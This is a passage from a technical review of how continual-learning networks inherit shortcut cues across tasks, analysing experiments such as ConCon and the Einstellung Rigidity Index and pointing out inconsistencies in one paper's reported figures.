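Different cues can also accumulate. In one sequence of three CelebA tasks, age was correlated with gender in the first task and with smiling in the second. Neither predicted age in the third task, but the networks mostly showed larger accuracy gaps for both. For EWC and learning without forgetting, however, the effect of the smiling cue was greater at intermediate stability than at the highest stability. Lee and colleagues suggest that a very stable network learns too little from the second task to pick up its cue. The relation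 between stability and forward transfer therefore depends on when the cue appears, since stability preserves a cue the network has already learned but can prevent it from learning a new one.

An inherited cue has a greater effect when the next task also contains it. Lee and colleagues repeated the two-task experiment with a moderately biased second task, at level 2 or 4. Overall dependence was higher, and the gap between networks with biased and unbiased first tasks was wider. Wang and Russakovsky similarly found that correlation in the fine-tuning data strengthens inheritance, and the persistent stamp in the two-weight model is consistent with this effect. *Where is the Truth?* (2024) examines the further problems that arise when a cue changes or reverses between tasks. *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning* adds that reliance on cues can also make forgetting worse.

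### Evidence inside the network

Lee and colleagues looked for the inherited cue in the networks' internal features. They gave EWC-trained networks the colour and greyscale versions of the second task's test pictures and recorded the responses of the layer just before the output. They then compared the two sets of responses with centred kernel alignment (CKA). If the matrices X and Y hold the responses to the two versions, with each feature's average subtracted, linear CKA is

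CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value is 1 if the two sets of responses match apart from a rotation or a change of overall scale, and 0 if they have no linear relation. A network that ignores colour should respond to both versions in nearly the same way and score close to 1.

CKA fell as the first task's colour bias increased and as the EWC penalty grew stronger, which agrees with the BMR results. The second task has its own output layer, so the network must have inherited features that respond to colour, not just the old rule linking colour to labels. A low CKA alone would not prove this, because a difference in the features need not affect the output, but the BMR results show that the answers changed too. This matters for Lee and colleagues' own remedy, which retrains only the last layer on balanced examples and, as they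 acknowledge, may leave the features beneath it biased.

### Why accuracy misses the inherited cue

These effects were hard to detect from the networks' accuracy on the second task. On the CIFAR and ImageNet tasks, accuracy was similar whether or not the first task had been biased, when compared at similar balances of stability and plasticity. Accuracy on the last of the ten CIFAR tasks was also roughly the same. On CelebA, accuracy differed in the same direction as DCA, but by less.

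Networks A and B in the earlier example show how this can happen. Dependence on colour makes a network get more answers wrong on one version of the pictures but can make it get more right on the other, and neither effect is visible in the average. Even a balanced test set, such as the CIFAR one with equal numbers of colour and greyscale pictures, will not reveal the problem if the experimenter reports only overall accuracy. Comparing accuracy between groups, or changing the cue in individual pictures, is more informative.

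These experiments show that networks inherit dependence on a cue, but not that networks with an inherited cue learn new tasks more slowly. Lee and colleagues measured the networks after training, which took 70 passes over the data in the CIFAR experiments, and did not compare learning speeds. Networks with similar final accuracy may have learned at different speeds. The finding that inherited dependence need not lower final accuracy does suggest that this dependence is a separate problem from a learning deficit and that the two need separate tests.

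### Language models trained in stages

Lee and colleagues also ran a two-task experiment on text, in which networks decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In MultiNLI, a standard dataset of such sentence pairs, words like "never" and "no" are common in contradictions, so a network can use them as a cue. Lee and colleagues trained networks on MultiNLI and then on WANLI, a newer dataset for the same task, and varied how strongly negation words predicted the label in one of them. Dependence on these words passed forwards and backwards, with the same relation to stability and plasticity as in the image experiments. They found a similar pattern in satellite pictures from different years, where the cue was the region of the world.

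No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to be equally direct in large language models. The closest is an experiment by Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They invented 20,000 people and linked each surname to attributes such as a birthplace, so that the surname determined the attribute with probability ρ. They first trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on descriptions of half these people. They then trained the models to answer questions about some of the same people and to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar ones.

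As ρ increased, the models refused fewer questions about unfamiliar people and remembered less about the familiar ones. Larger models did no better. This could mean that reliance on surnames learned in the first stage interfered with learning to refuse in the second. But surnames still predicted the answers in the second stage, so the models could have learned or strengthened that reliance there. A clean test would remove the correlation from the second stage and compare models trained with and without it in the first.

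A cue dependence that remains after fine-tuning may not come from pre-training. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) reports that a pre-trained language model still relied on individual words after fine-tuning on data reweighted to reduce that reliance, but so did older kinds of network trained from scratch on such data. On one of the three datasets, only the networks trained from scratch showed strong evidence of this reliance, so pre-training cannot have been its source there.

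Other recent work covers related questions but leaves this one open:

- Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three fine-tuning methods on data with cues in 10% or 90% of the examples. More cues often made the models worse, though not always. The cues appeared within a single stage of training.
- *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that social biases in pre-trained models remain when users adapt the models with prompts. The correlation between the biases before and after was at least 0.94 for gender in a task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Prompting does not change a model's weights, however, so there is no second task to learn.
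- *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) describes pre-training correlations that carry over into all later predictions, but it builds this into its causal model of the training process. That is an argument for why transfer should occur rather than a staged comparison.
- *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied a model with 32 billion parameters that began to give harmful answers to general questions after fine-tuning on insecure computer code. Here an unwanted habit spread between topics after one stage of fine-tuning.

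None of these studies tests whether dependence on a cue passes between successive stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of labelled answers.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, use "spurious forgetting" for cases in which a model seems to lose knowledge but has only lost the ability to apply it to a task. This is different from dependence on a shortcut cue, and their experiment involved no such cue. They taught a model to answer questions about invented people and then trained it on questions about new ones. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. But after brief retraining on half of the old questions, the model answered about 96% of the other half correctly, even at the end of the second task, so it had kept the knowledge.

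Zheng and colleagues' remedy, freezing the model's lowest layers, could nevertheless affect cues. It raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%. Freezing layers favours stability, which increased forward transfer in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Frozen layers might therefore preserve a cue from the first task along with the useful knowledge, but Zheng and colleagues' experiment could not test this because it contained no cue.

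## What happens when each task has its own cue

Most of Lee and colleagues' sequences contain one cue, which predicts the label in some tasks and not in others. Data collected over several years may instead contain a succession of cues, because cameras, suppliers and locations change. An early version of *Where is the Truth?* describes a wildlife biologist whose husky photographs all show snow. The biologist asks colleagues for pictures of animals with and without snow, but the colleague who sends the huskies has put a watermark on every one. Some of the older photographs also have watermarks, spread over all the species. Snow therefore identifies huskies only in the first batch, and watermarks identify them only in the second. Training a network on all the photographs at once would favor learning what a husky looks like, but a network trained on the batches in sequence might just replace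 the first cue with the second.

### Features that work only within one task

*Continual Feature Selection* (Lesort, 2022) introduced the term "local spurious feature" for a feature that separates the classes within a task but not across the whole series. Suppose a network must tell squares from circles, and the squares are red and the circles blue in the first task, with the colours swapped in the second. Colour always identifies the shape within either task, but gives no information once the tasks are combined. The network could fail even on a test set with exactly the same mixture of pictures as the two tasks together, because it never trained on that mixture.

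Local spurious features can also arise without an artificial cue such as a watermark. A network trained to separate cars from cats can learn to rely on wheels, which do not separate cars from the trucks introduced two tasks later. Wheels are a real part of a car, so they are not a shortcut cue in the usual sense, but they are not enough to identify a car.

To test whether classifiers rely on such features, Lesort split four ordinary image datasets (CIFAR-10 and collections of birds, flowers and pets) into five tasks each, with different classes in every task. A frozen, pre-trained network supplied the features. Lesort trained a separate linear output layer for each task and then froze it, so forgetting was impossible. Lesort then tested the same weights twice, first using only the output layer for each image's own task, and then picking the class with the highest score across all the layers.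 Accuracy was considerably lower in the second test.

Part of that drop must come from the larger number of options. To estimate this part, Lesort used a classifier that only compares each picture with the average features of every class, and its accuracy dropped much less. Some layers might also have produced larger outputs than others, but a version of the linear layer that ignores the size of its weights gave similar results to the ordinary one. Lesort concludes that the layers had relied on local spurious features. This conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect, because distances to class averages are all on the same scale, while the outputs of separately trained layers may not be, even when their weights have the same size.

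Lesort also tested a cue that changed with every task. Networks had to tell means of transport (including horses) from other animals in CIFAR-10 pictures, each with a tiny coloured square added. The square had one colour for each class, and each of the ten tasks used a new pair of colours. Every task included the full set of pictures, so the core features were always available. After one task, networks scored almost perfectly on pictures with squares and close to chance on pictures without them. Over the ten tasks, average accuracy on pictures without squares stayed below 70%, compared with 96.73% for a network trained without squares.

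Ten changes of colour were therefore not enough to make the networks rely on the objects. However, the comparison was with a network that never saw a square, rather than one trained on all ten colour schemes together, so it cannot separate the effect of task order from the effect of the squares. Lesort recommends replay because mixing old data with new recreates the conditions of joint training.

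### The ConCon pictures

In *Where is the Truth?*, Busch, Kamath and colleagues tested replay with a buffer large enough to hold all the old data. Their dataset, ConCon, consists of computer-generated pictures of four objects, each a cube, sphere or cylinder, small or large, metal or rubber, and in one of eight colours. The correct answer for a picture is "yes" if it contains a sphere and a small cube, and "no" otherwise. This rule holds in all three tasks, but each task also has its own cue: a blue object in the first, a metal object in the second and a large object in the third.

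ConCon has two versions. In the strict version, each task's cue appears in all of that task's "yes" pictures and none of its "no" pictures. The other two cues appear at random, so a metal object in the first task, for example, doesn't help predict the answer. In the disjoint version, each cue appears only in the "yes" pictures of its own task.

Each task has 6,000 training pictures, half of them labelled "yes". For the cue-free test, Busch and colleagues generated 1,500 pictures in which blue, metal and large objects occur at random in both classes, so that only the true rule gives the answer. A ResNet-18 trained directly on such pictures reached 97.0%, compared with 50% for guessing, which confirms that the network can learn the rule.

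### Which rules fit the training pictures

Let G mean that a picture contains a sphere and a small cube, and let B, M and L mean that it contains a blue object, a metal object and a large object, respectively. Each of these four statements can be true or false, which gives 16 combinations, and the two versions of ConCon show the network different ones.

In the strict version, the "yes" pictures of the first task have G and B, while M and L vary freely. Together, the "yes" pictures of the three tasks include every combination of G with at least one cue. The "no" pictures of the first task lack both G and B, so across the three tasks the "no" pictures include every combination without G in which at least one cue is missing. A rule R that answers all of them correctly must satisfy

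G and (B or M or L) ⇒ R ⇒ G or (B and M and L)

where ⇒ means "implies". In the disjoint version, every "yes" picture has G and exactly one cue, and every "no" picture has neither G nor any cue. The condition is therefore much looser:

G and (exactly one of B, M, L) ⇒ R ⇒ G or B or M or L

| | Disjoint | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations that require "yes" | 3 | 7 |
| Combinations that require "no" | 1 | 7 |
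| Combinations absent from training | 12 | 2 |
| Rules that fit all three tasks | 4,096 | 4 |

Each absent combination doubles the number of rules that fit, because a rule can give either answer to it.

One of the 4,096 disjoint rules is "yes if the picture contains any cue seen so far". A network can learn "blue" on the first task, extend the rule to "blue or metal" on the second, and extend it again to "blue, metal or large" on the third. It will classify every training picture correctly, old or new, without having to detect a sphere or a cube.

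The same strategy fails in the strict version as soon as the second task begins. If metal and rubber are equally likely, about 94% of the first task's "no" pictures contain at least one metal object among the four, and the extended rule gets all of these wrong. The four rules that fit are G, "G and at least one cue", "G or all three cues", and a combination of the last two. All of them include G, and G alone is the simplest.

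A network could still learn the rule "G or all three cues". No training picture with the answer "no" contains a blue, a metal and a large object, so a network following this rule would answer every training picture correctly. But if every colour, material and size is equally likely, about 36% of the "no" pictures in the cue-free test contain all three, and the network would score only about 82% on that test.

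### Joint, shuffled and cumulative training

Busch and colleagues compared three ways of training on the same 18,000 pictures. Joint training starts from random weights and uses all the pictures at once. Cumulative training begins with the first task, continues on the first and second together, and ends with all three. This is equivalent to replay with an unlimited buffer, and researchers usually treat its performance as the best a continual learning method could achieve. Shuffled training has the same three growing stages, but it first splits the pictures at random into three batches, so every batch mixes tasks and cues.

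They also tested methods that store 100 old pictures or none. DER in the table below is a simpler form of DER++ that matches the stored output scores but not the stored labels. The figures are ResNet-18 accuracies in per cent after the final stage, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Disjoint: first task | Disjoint: cue-free | Strict: first task | Strict: cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
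| Joint | 100.0 | 50.0 | 98.2 | 95.7 |
| Shuffled | 100.0 | 50.0 | 95.2 | 89.5 |
| Cumulative | 100.0 | 49.9 | 85.9 | 72.6 |
| Experience replay | 100.0 | 50.1 | 54.6 | 51.0 |
| DER | 99.2 | 50.2 | 52.8 | 49.1 |
| Progressive networks | 100.0 | 47.9 | 100.0 | 49.2 |
| EWC | 50.1 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 50.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 50.0 |

Generative replay and three other methods with buffers also scored between 47% and 52% on both cue-free tests. One of those three, BGS, balances its buffer by class and cue.

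On the disjoint version, even joint training scored 50%, so the order of the tasks cannot be the cause. Several methods prevented any forgetting of the first task, but the networks were relying on a cue. Their errors are consistent with answering "yes" to any cue seen so far. After the second and third tasks, most networks answered "yes" to almost every cue-free picture. These pictures contain four randomly chosen objects, which nearly always include one that is metal or large.

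The results differ in the strict version, where joint training scored 95.7%, close to the 97.0% of a network trained without informative cues. Experience replay scored 51.0%, but this is little evidence about rigidity because the network, with only 100 stored pictures, had also forgotten most of the first task and mainly followed the latest cue. Progressive networks forgot nothing but still scored 49.2%. They have a separate column for each task, so they can keep one cue for each without reconciling them.

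### Splitting the gap on the strict version

The more informative comparison is between joint and cumulative training, which differ by 23.1 points. In the final stage, both networks train on the same pictures for 50 passes. They differ only in their starting weights, which are random for the joint network and inherited from two earlier stages for the cumulative one, so the joint network serves as the from-scratch baseline for that stage. Busch and colleagues call the failure "insidious continual confounding" because it appears only when the network is trained on the tasks in sequence.

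The shuffled network separates two possible causes of the gap. It also trains in three stages, but no batch of its data has a single cue that solves it. It scored 6.2 points below the joint network, which is an estimate of how much training in stages lowers the score. The cumulative network scored a further 16.9 points lower, which is an estimate of how much the score drops when each cue coincides with a task.

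The standard deviations over the five runs were 2.0 points for joint training, 4.6 for shuffled and 5.8 for cumulative. This gives a standard error of about 2.3 points for the 6-point difference and 3.3 for the 17-point difference. Chance variation between runs is very unlikely to explain the larger difference, but the smaller one is only a rough estimate.

### How far this is evidence of rigidity

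This experiment comes closer than the others described so far to showing rigidity as Gu and Shi define it. A network with a history of cues failed to learn a core feature that a fresh network learned from the same pictures. A shortage of counterexamples doesn't explain the failure, because the rule "blue means yes" is wrong on about half of the pictures in the second and third tasks, or about a third of all the pictures in the final stage. In the two-weight model, a reversed cue produced large errors that quickly revived learning, but the ResNet received thousands of such corrections and still finished far behind the fresh network.

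By the end, the cumulative network classified 99.7% of its training pictures correctly, so it had not simply kept answering "blue". But it classified only 86–91% of new pictures from the same three tasks correctly, compared with 98–99% for the joint network, so it must have memorised many of the training pictures. Busch and colleagues suggest that this overfitting may explain part of the failure and that it deserves further study. The overfitting is compatible with a cue habit, because a network that starts with the wrong rule could correct its mistakes by memorising the exceptions instead of finding a better rule. We can't tell from the final accuracy alone whether that happened.

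With the cues present, accuracy averaged over the three tasks was 98.8% for joint training, 95.7% for shuffled and 88.6% for cumulative. On the cue-free test, these averages were lower by 3, 6 and 16 percentage points. The cumulative network therefore had the lowest accuracy on both tests and the largest drop when the cues stopped being informative.

The "no" pictures with all three cues might account for most of that last drop. They make up about 18% of the cue-free test. A network that answered all of them wrongly and scored 88.6% on everything else would score about 72%, close to the observed 72.6%. This explanation is plausible because those are the only pictures without G on which training never contradicted the old cues, though the match may be a coincidence. Busch and colleagues report accuracy separately for "yes" and "no" pictures, and dividing the "no" pictures further by number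 of cues would test the explanation.

General effects of staged training could also account for more than 6 of the 23 points. Ash and Adams found a similar drop in accuracy without any cue. Their ResNet-18 scored 74.4% after a warm start on half of CIFAR-10, compared with 78.0% from random weights. Subtracting the shuffled result removes this drop only if it is the same for both staged networks, and it may be larger when the network can solve the first task with an easy cue.

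Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, describe a mechanism that could produce such a difference. If the weights grow during early training, the effective learning rate (the size of the training steps relative to the size of the weights) falls. Each later step then changes the network less, and the features learned first may stay in place. Raising the effective learning rate again improved generalisation in their warm-started networks. If the blue cue made the weights grow more than a shuffled batch did, part of the 17-point gap would come from a general resistance to change caused by the cue. Raising the effective learning rate at the start of each stage, in both shuffled and cumulative training, would test this. A much smaller gap would suggest that the features had become hard to change, regardless of what they responded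 to.

The shuffled network could also start learning the true rule one stage earlier than the cumulative one, because its first batch already contained pictures that contradicted every cue. The cumulative network saw no pictures that contradicted blue until its second stage. Some of the 17-point gap may therefore come from this head start rather than from harm to the cumulative network. The head start cannot explain the full gap, because the joint network did not have it and still did best.

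These figures come from one artificial dataset with the cues in one order, and Busch and colleagues tuned the training settings only a little. Blue objects are also much less common than metal or large ones, so a sequence that began with a different cue might give a different gap.

### A model that starts with ready-made features

Busch and colleagues repeated the experiment with a neuro-symbolic model, and the gap almost disappeared. The first part of this model, pretrained on similar scenes, divides a picture into objects and describes the shape, size, material and colour of each. Only the second part trains on ConCon, learning a rule from these descriptions. The model scored 70.8% with joint training, 70.1% with shuffled training and 69.9% with cumulative training on the strict version's cue-free test, with standard deviations below one point.

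The model learned the first cue. After the first stage of cumulative training, it scored 99.8% on new pictures from that task, compared with 88.4% under joint training, which discourages reliance on blue. By the end of cumulative training, its score on the first task had fallen to 88.6%, almost the same as with joint training. Learning a cue first therefore does not cause lasting harm in every model.

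One interpretation is that the harm to the ResNet lies in its visual features. If a network can solve the first task by detecting blue, training puts little pressure on it to develop detectors for spheres and small cubes, and it may have difficulty learning them later. The neuro-symbolic model starts with the necessary descriptions and, like the two-weight model, only needs to change their weights.

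The comparison has a weakness, because the neuro-symbolic model learns the rule poorly under any conditions. It reached only 80.3% when trained directly on cue-free pictures, and its joint score on the strict version was below the cumulative ResNet's 72.6%, so it had less accuracy to lose in sequential training. The model also trained for 150 passes per stage instead of 50, which may have given it more time to recover. With a buffer of 100 pictures, its score fell to 61.2%, so it still needed the old data.

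### Colour in ordinary photographs

Busch and colleagues also looked for the effect in photographs from ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-18 on three pairs of classes that can usually be told apart by colour: arctic foxes (white) and jellyfish (blue), broccoli (green) and snowmobiles (white), and tiger sharks (blue) and tree frogs (green). Two of the six classes share each colour, so colour is a local spurious feature in Lesort's sense. Over five runs, joint training averaged 91.7% and cumulative training 89.3%.

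The gap was larger in a second experiment with 24 kinds of animal and object, which Busch and colleagues grouped into six classes by colour and by whether they have four legs. Joint training averaged 85.3% over the three tasks and cumulative training 79.7%. The colours were only approximate. The "green" class consisted of cheetahs, deer, lions and leopards, presumably because their surroundings were green.

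Neither experiment had a shuffled control, and both gaps are small enough for staged training alone to explain them. The 2.4-point gap is smaller than the 3.6 points that Ash and Adams found on CIFAR-10 without any cue. In the second experiment, the cumulative network was more than 7 points behind on each of the first two tasks but less than 2 points behind on the last, although its final stage included all the pictures. Ash and Adams observed that a warm-started network gets much smaller gradients from pictures it has already seen than from new ones. If that happened here, the network would learn little more from the old pictures, with or without a colour cue. A shuffled control, with the same photographs split at random into three batches, would show how much of either gap is due to colour.

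## The Einstellung Rigidity Index and what its experiment shows

Busch and colleagues measured final accuracy on cue-free pictures, which shows whether a network has learned the core features but not how quickly it learned them. Gu and Shi's Einstellung Rigidity Index (ERI) also accounts for learning speed. It compares a sequentially trained network with a baseline trained from scratch, on a task that contains a known cue. Gu and Shi tested the index in one experiment, where it did not indicate rigidity, but the experiment's design made it unlikely to do so.

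### The three components

In the formulas below, a subscript 0 marks the scratch baseline, and a letter without a subscript refers to the sequentially trained network.

Adaptation Delay (AD) compares the times at which the two networks first reach a threshold accuracy τ on pictures with the cue:

AD(τ) = T(τ) − T₀(τ)

T counts epochs, or passes over the training data. A negative value means that the sequentially trained network got there first.

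Performance Deficit (PD) compares their final accuracies, A, on pictures with the cue:

PD = A₀ − A

A positive value means the sequentially trained network had lower final accuracy. Gu and Shi take the final accuracy from the point in training where the network did best on a separate validation set.

The third component, relative suboptimal feature reliance (SFR_rel), compares the two networks' dependence on the cue. If M is a network's accuracy on the same pictures with the cue masked, its masking delta is Δ = A − M, and

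SFR_rel = Δ − Δ₀

A positive value usually means the sequentially trained network gains more from the cue than the baseline does. The signs are harder to interpret when the cue lowers accuracy, because both deltas can be negative. For these cases, Gu and Shi add a variant based on magnitude, |Δ| − |Δ₀|, which compares how strongly the cue affects each network, whether it raises or lowers accuracy.

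### The warning pattern

Gu and Shi treat the combination of an AD far below zero, a PD of zero or less, and a positive SFR_rel as a red flag for fast, cue-dependent learning.

A negative AD can be a sign of shortcut reliance, because a network that already responds to the cue can use it at once, as the two-weight model did when the blue stamps persisted. A negative AD is not enough evidence on its own, because useful features from the first task also speed up learning.

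Suppose a network trained on watermarked cartons then learns watermarked crates. It reaches 60% accuracy after 6 epochs, while a baseline trained from scratch takes 20, so AD is −14. The sequentially trained network finishes at 92% accuracy and the baseline at 90%, so PD is −2 points. With the watermarks masked, their accuracies fall to 62% and 80%. The masking deltas are therefore 30 and 10 points, which makes SFR_rel +20. All three values match the red-flag pattern, and the sequentially trained network has learned less about crates than the baseline.

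The last two components are not independent, however. Substituting the definition of Δ gives

PD + SFR_rel = M₀ − M

The right-hand side is the deficit on masked pictures, 18 points in the example, which directly measures whether the network has failed to learn the core features. But the red flag can also appear when this deficit is negative. If the sequentially trained network scores 92% with watermarks and 82% without, and the baseline scores 80% and 76%, then PD is −12 and SFR_rel is +6. A sufficiently negative AD would complete the pattern, even though the network recognises unmarked crates better than the baseline does while depending more on the cue. Reporting the masked deficit alongside the index would distinguish this case from a failure to learn the core features.

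### Measuring the delay

Gu and Shi use a threshold of 0.6. Because accuracy fluctuates between epochs, they smooth each curve over a three-epoch window before finding where it crosses the threshold. This makes a single epoch of unusually high accuracy less likely to count as a crossing.

They also count "effective epochs" to make methods with replay comparable to the others. A network that replays old pictures does more work in each pass over the new ones. If half of every batch came from the buffer, for example, one pass over the new task would involve twice as many pictures as under plain fine-tuning.

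Some networks do not reach the threshold within the 50 epochs allowed. Their crossing times are censored, meaning we know only that they exceed 50 epochs. An average of the recorded times leaves these networks out, so the number of failures matters as much as the average.

The following delays are in effective epochs, and a dash means that Gu and Shi report no crossing.

| Method | τ = 0.30 | τ = 0.40 | τ = 0.50 | τ = 0.55 | τ = 0.60 |
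|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −3.0 | −6.7 | −7.7 | −9.0 | −15.0 |
| Online EWC | −3.0 | −6.3 | −7.7 | −10.0 | −13.0 |
| DER++ | −3.0 | −7.0 | −10.3 | −15.0 | −16.3 |
| GPM | −3.0 | −7.0 | −9.7 | −12.7 | −3.0 |
| Deep generative replay | −1.3 | +20.7 | – | – | – |

Four of the five methods were faster than the baseline at every threshold, so this finding does not depend on the choice of 0.6, although the size of the lead does. The final accuracies of these four methods on patched pictures averaged between 0.600 and 0.606, and the baseline's averaged 0.628, so the curves are nearly flat at 0.6. A difference of one percentage point in accuracy can then move the crossing by many epochs or prevent it. This may be why GPM's lead falls from 12.7 epochs to 3.0 between the last two thresholds, either because some of its runs crossed late or because the last average covers fewer runs.

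Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, discuss two ways of measuring adaptation without a threshold. The learning curve area averages accuracy after 0, 1, 2 and so on up to K training examples:

LCA = (Z₀ + Z₁ + … + Z_K) / (K + 1)

where Z_k is the accuracy after k examples. Despite its name, it is an average level and not a rate of improvement. A network that stays at 70% throughout has a higher value than one that climbs from 50% to 70%. Inamdar and colleagues therefore propose "per-shot plasticity", which measures the improvement that the added examples bring.

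Adaptation Delay also mixes the effects of a head start and faster learning. A threshold-free measure would avoid the problems of flat curves and missing crossings, but it would still favor networks that use the cue. Measuring the learning curve on masked pictures would show how quickly each network learns the core features.

### The experiment and its results

Gu and Shi used CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs whose 100 classes are grouped into 20 superclasses. The networks first learned to recognise eight superclasses and then four. In the second task, pictures from two of the four superclasses carried a magenta patch of 4 × 4 pixels, which covered less than 2% of the picture. Gu and Shi added the patch after random cropping and flipping, so that it always appeared in the same place. They masked it with a black square.

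They trained a ResNet-18 with plain fine-tuning, online EWC, DER++, GPM and deep generative replay (DGR), and compared each with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the second task. They report averages over four random seeds. In the table below, the first five columns of figures are for the two patched superclasses, and the last gives accuracy on the two unpatched ones. The masking deltas can be calculated from the two accuracies before them.

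| Method | With patch | Patch masked | Masking delta | PD | SFR_rel | Other two superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch baseline | 0.628 | 0.608 | +0.020 | – | – | 0.706 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.600 | 0.695 | −0.095 | 0.028 | −0.115 | 0.793 |
| Online EWC | 0.606 | 0.691 | −0.085 | 0.022 | −0.105 | 0.804 |
| DER++ | 0.601 | 0.676 | −0.075 | 0.027 | −0.095 | 0.796 |
| GPM | 0.602 | 0.694 | −0.092 | 0.026 | −0.112 | 0.792 |
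| DGR | 0.381 | 0.502 | −0.121 | 0.247 | −0.141 | 0.730 |

For DER++, the deficit is 0.628 − 0.601 = 0.027. Its masking delta is 0.601 − 0.676 = −0.075, and the baseline's is 0.628 − 0.608 = +0.020. The relative reliance is therefore −0.075 − 0.020 = −0.095.

None of the five methods showed the red-flag pattern. Four learned faster than the baseline, as the pattern requires, but all five finished slightly or considerably lower than the baseline and had a negative SFR_rel. Gu and Shi call this combination "benign avoidance" and conclude that the patch distracted the sequentially trained networks instead of giving them a shortcut.

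The small deficits are less certain than the masking effect. The standard deviation of PD was 0.020 for fine-tuning, 0.046 for EWC, 0.008 for DER++ and 0.026 for GPM. With four runs each, only the DER++ deficit is clearly above zero, and all four deficits depend on the same baseline runs. SFR_rel had standard deviations of about 0.03, so its negative sign is much more certain.

The masked deficit gives stronger evidence against rigidity than the index does. The four faster methods scored 7 to 9 points above the baseline with the patch covered, and 9 to 10 points above it on the two superclasses that never had a patch. These networks seem to have gained a general advantage from having learned eight other superclasses, and they lost it only when the patch was visible.

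### Generative replay

DGR has by far the largest deficit, 0.247, and it never reached the 0.6 threshold. It is also the only method with a positive masked deficit (0.608 − 0.502 = 0.106), so it learned less about the patched superclasses than a fresh network. But it gained nothing from the patch, since covering the patch raised its accuracy by 12 points, more than for any other method.

Gu and Shi call this rigidity and suggest that overly general imitations of the old pictures prevented the network from finding features specific to the new task. Here, "rigidity" means that the network adapts poorly even though it does not habitually rely on the cue. This differs from the failure that the red flag describes.

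Their explanation also has to account for the other two superclasses, where DGR beat the baseline by 2.4 points. A general obstacle to new learning should have lowered accuracy there too. Another possibility is that the two patched superclasses happened to resemble some of the old ones, so the imitated pictures competed with them during training. Repeating the experiment with the patch on the other two superclasses would help decide between these explanations.

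Part of Gu and Shi's argument is that DGR remembered the first task as well as the other methods did, with a first-task accuracy of 0.682 compared with 0.678 to 0.691 for the others. But plain fine-tuning, which does nothing to prevent forgetting, scored 0.684. Inamdar and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on sequences of CIFAR-100 tasks, and after plain fine-tuning its accuracy on old tasks was often close to chance. Their sequences had 10 or 20 tasks, which gives a network more opportunity to forget. Even so, the near-identical figures in Gu and Shi's table would be easier to explain if they were measured at the end of the first task, before the methods diverged, in which case they would not measure retention.

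### A negative delta does not mean avoidance

"Benign avoidance" suggests that the sequentially trained networks ignored the patch. A network that ignored the patch would give the same answers without it, so its masking delta would be near zero as long as the mask itself did no harm. The scratch baseline comes closest to this. Its delta of +0.020 is smaller than the standard deviation of its masked accuracy (0.033), so four runs are too few to show that it used the patch at all.

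The sequentially trained networks had deltas between −0.075 and −0.121, so the patch affected them more than it affected the baseline. The magnitude variant, which measures this difference, is 0.075 − 0.020 = +0.055 for DER++ and ranges from +0.065 to +0.101 for the other methods. Continual training stopped the networks from benefiting from the patch, but it did not make them less sensitive to it.

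The direction of the effect is surprising because the networks had trained on these superclasses with the patch in place, and networks normally do best on pictures like those they trained on. Gu and Shi suggest that features from the first task, together with the constraints against forgetting, pushed the networks towards the content of the pictures and away from the patch. That could explain why the patch didn't help the networks, but not why they scored 7 to 12 points lower with it. The constraints also cannot be the main cause, because plain fine-tuning has none and its delta (−0.095) was larger in size than those of EWC, DER++ and GPM.

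The networks could also have learned to associate the magenta patch slightly more with one of the two patched superclasses than with the other. The patch would then make them misclassify some pictures of the second superclass as the first, and covering it would remove those errors. Delta would be negative even though the networks depended on the cue. Comparing accuracy on each superclass with and without the patch would show whether this happened.

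All of these deltas are harder to interpret because the mask, a black square, is a new object in the picture and may affect each network differently. For the baseline, a small benefit from removing the patch could hide a small harm from adding the square. Gu and Shi recommend controls when the cue is unknown, including masks of the same size in random places, masks of other colours, and the same masks on classes without the cue. These controls would be just as useful for a known patch.

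### Contradictions in the published account

Gu and Shi's text does not always agree with their table, and some of the differences would change the verdict.

- **Performance Deficit.** One passage gives an average of −0.11 for the continual learners and +0.107 for DGR. The table gives +0.022 to +0.028 and +0.247. The signs in the passage match the masked deficits calculated from the table, and the DGR figure matches almost exactly (0.106), but the other four are −0.07 to −0.09. The passage may describe masked pictures or an earlier set of runs.
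- **The baseline's masking delta.** The abstract and one part of the results state that the baseline gained slightly from the patch, in line with the +0.020 in the table. Another part of the results, and the caption of a plot, state that masking improved accuracy for every model, which would make the baseline's delta negative.
- **Relative reliance.** The table gives a negative value for every method. A later passage describes a small positive value and concludes that continual learners were less harmed by the patch than the baseline.
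- **The conclusion.** That same passage calls the continual learners "more rigid" with respect to the patch. The discussion states that the results do not indicate Einstellung-like rigidity.

In the disputed passage, AD and PD are negative and SFR_rel is positive, which is exactly the red-flag pattern. The table is more credible because its deficits and relative reliances follow from its accuracies by subtraction, and because it agrees with the abstract and the discussion. A reader who took the figures from the passage alone would reach the opposite conclusion to the one the table supports.

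The delays raise smaller questions. The label on their plot says that 15 of the 35 combinations of method and threshold have no crossing, but the plot shows values for 31 of the 35. The label may include combinations in which only some runs failed. All the published delays are multiples of one third, which fits an average over three runs better than one over four. The heading of the learning-curve plot describes an average of patched and masked accuracy, but its legend and caption refer only to patched accuracy. If the delays came from the averaged curves, the sequentially trained networks' higher masked accuracy would have helped them cross the thresholds early.

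### What the patch could test

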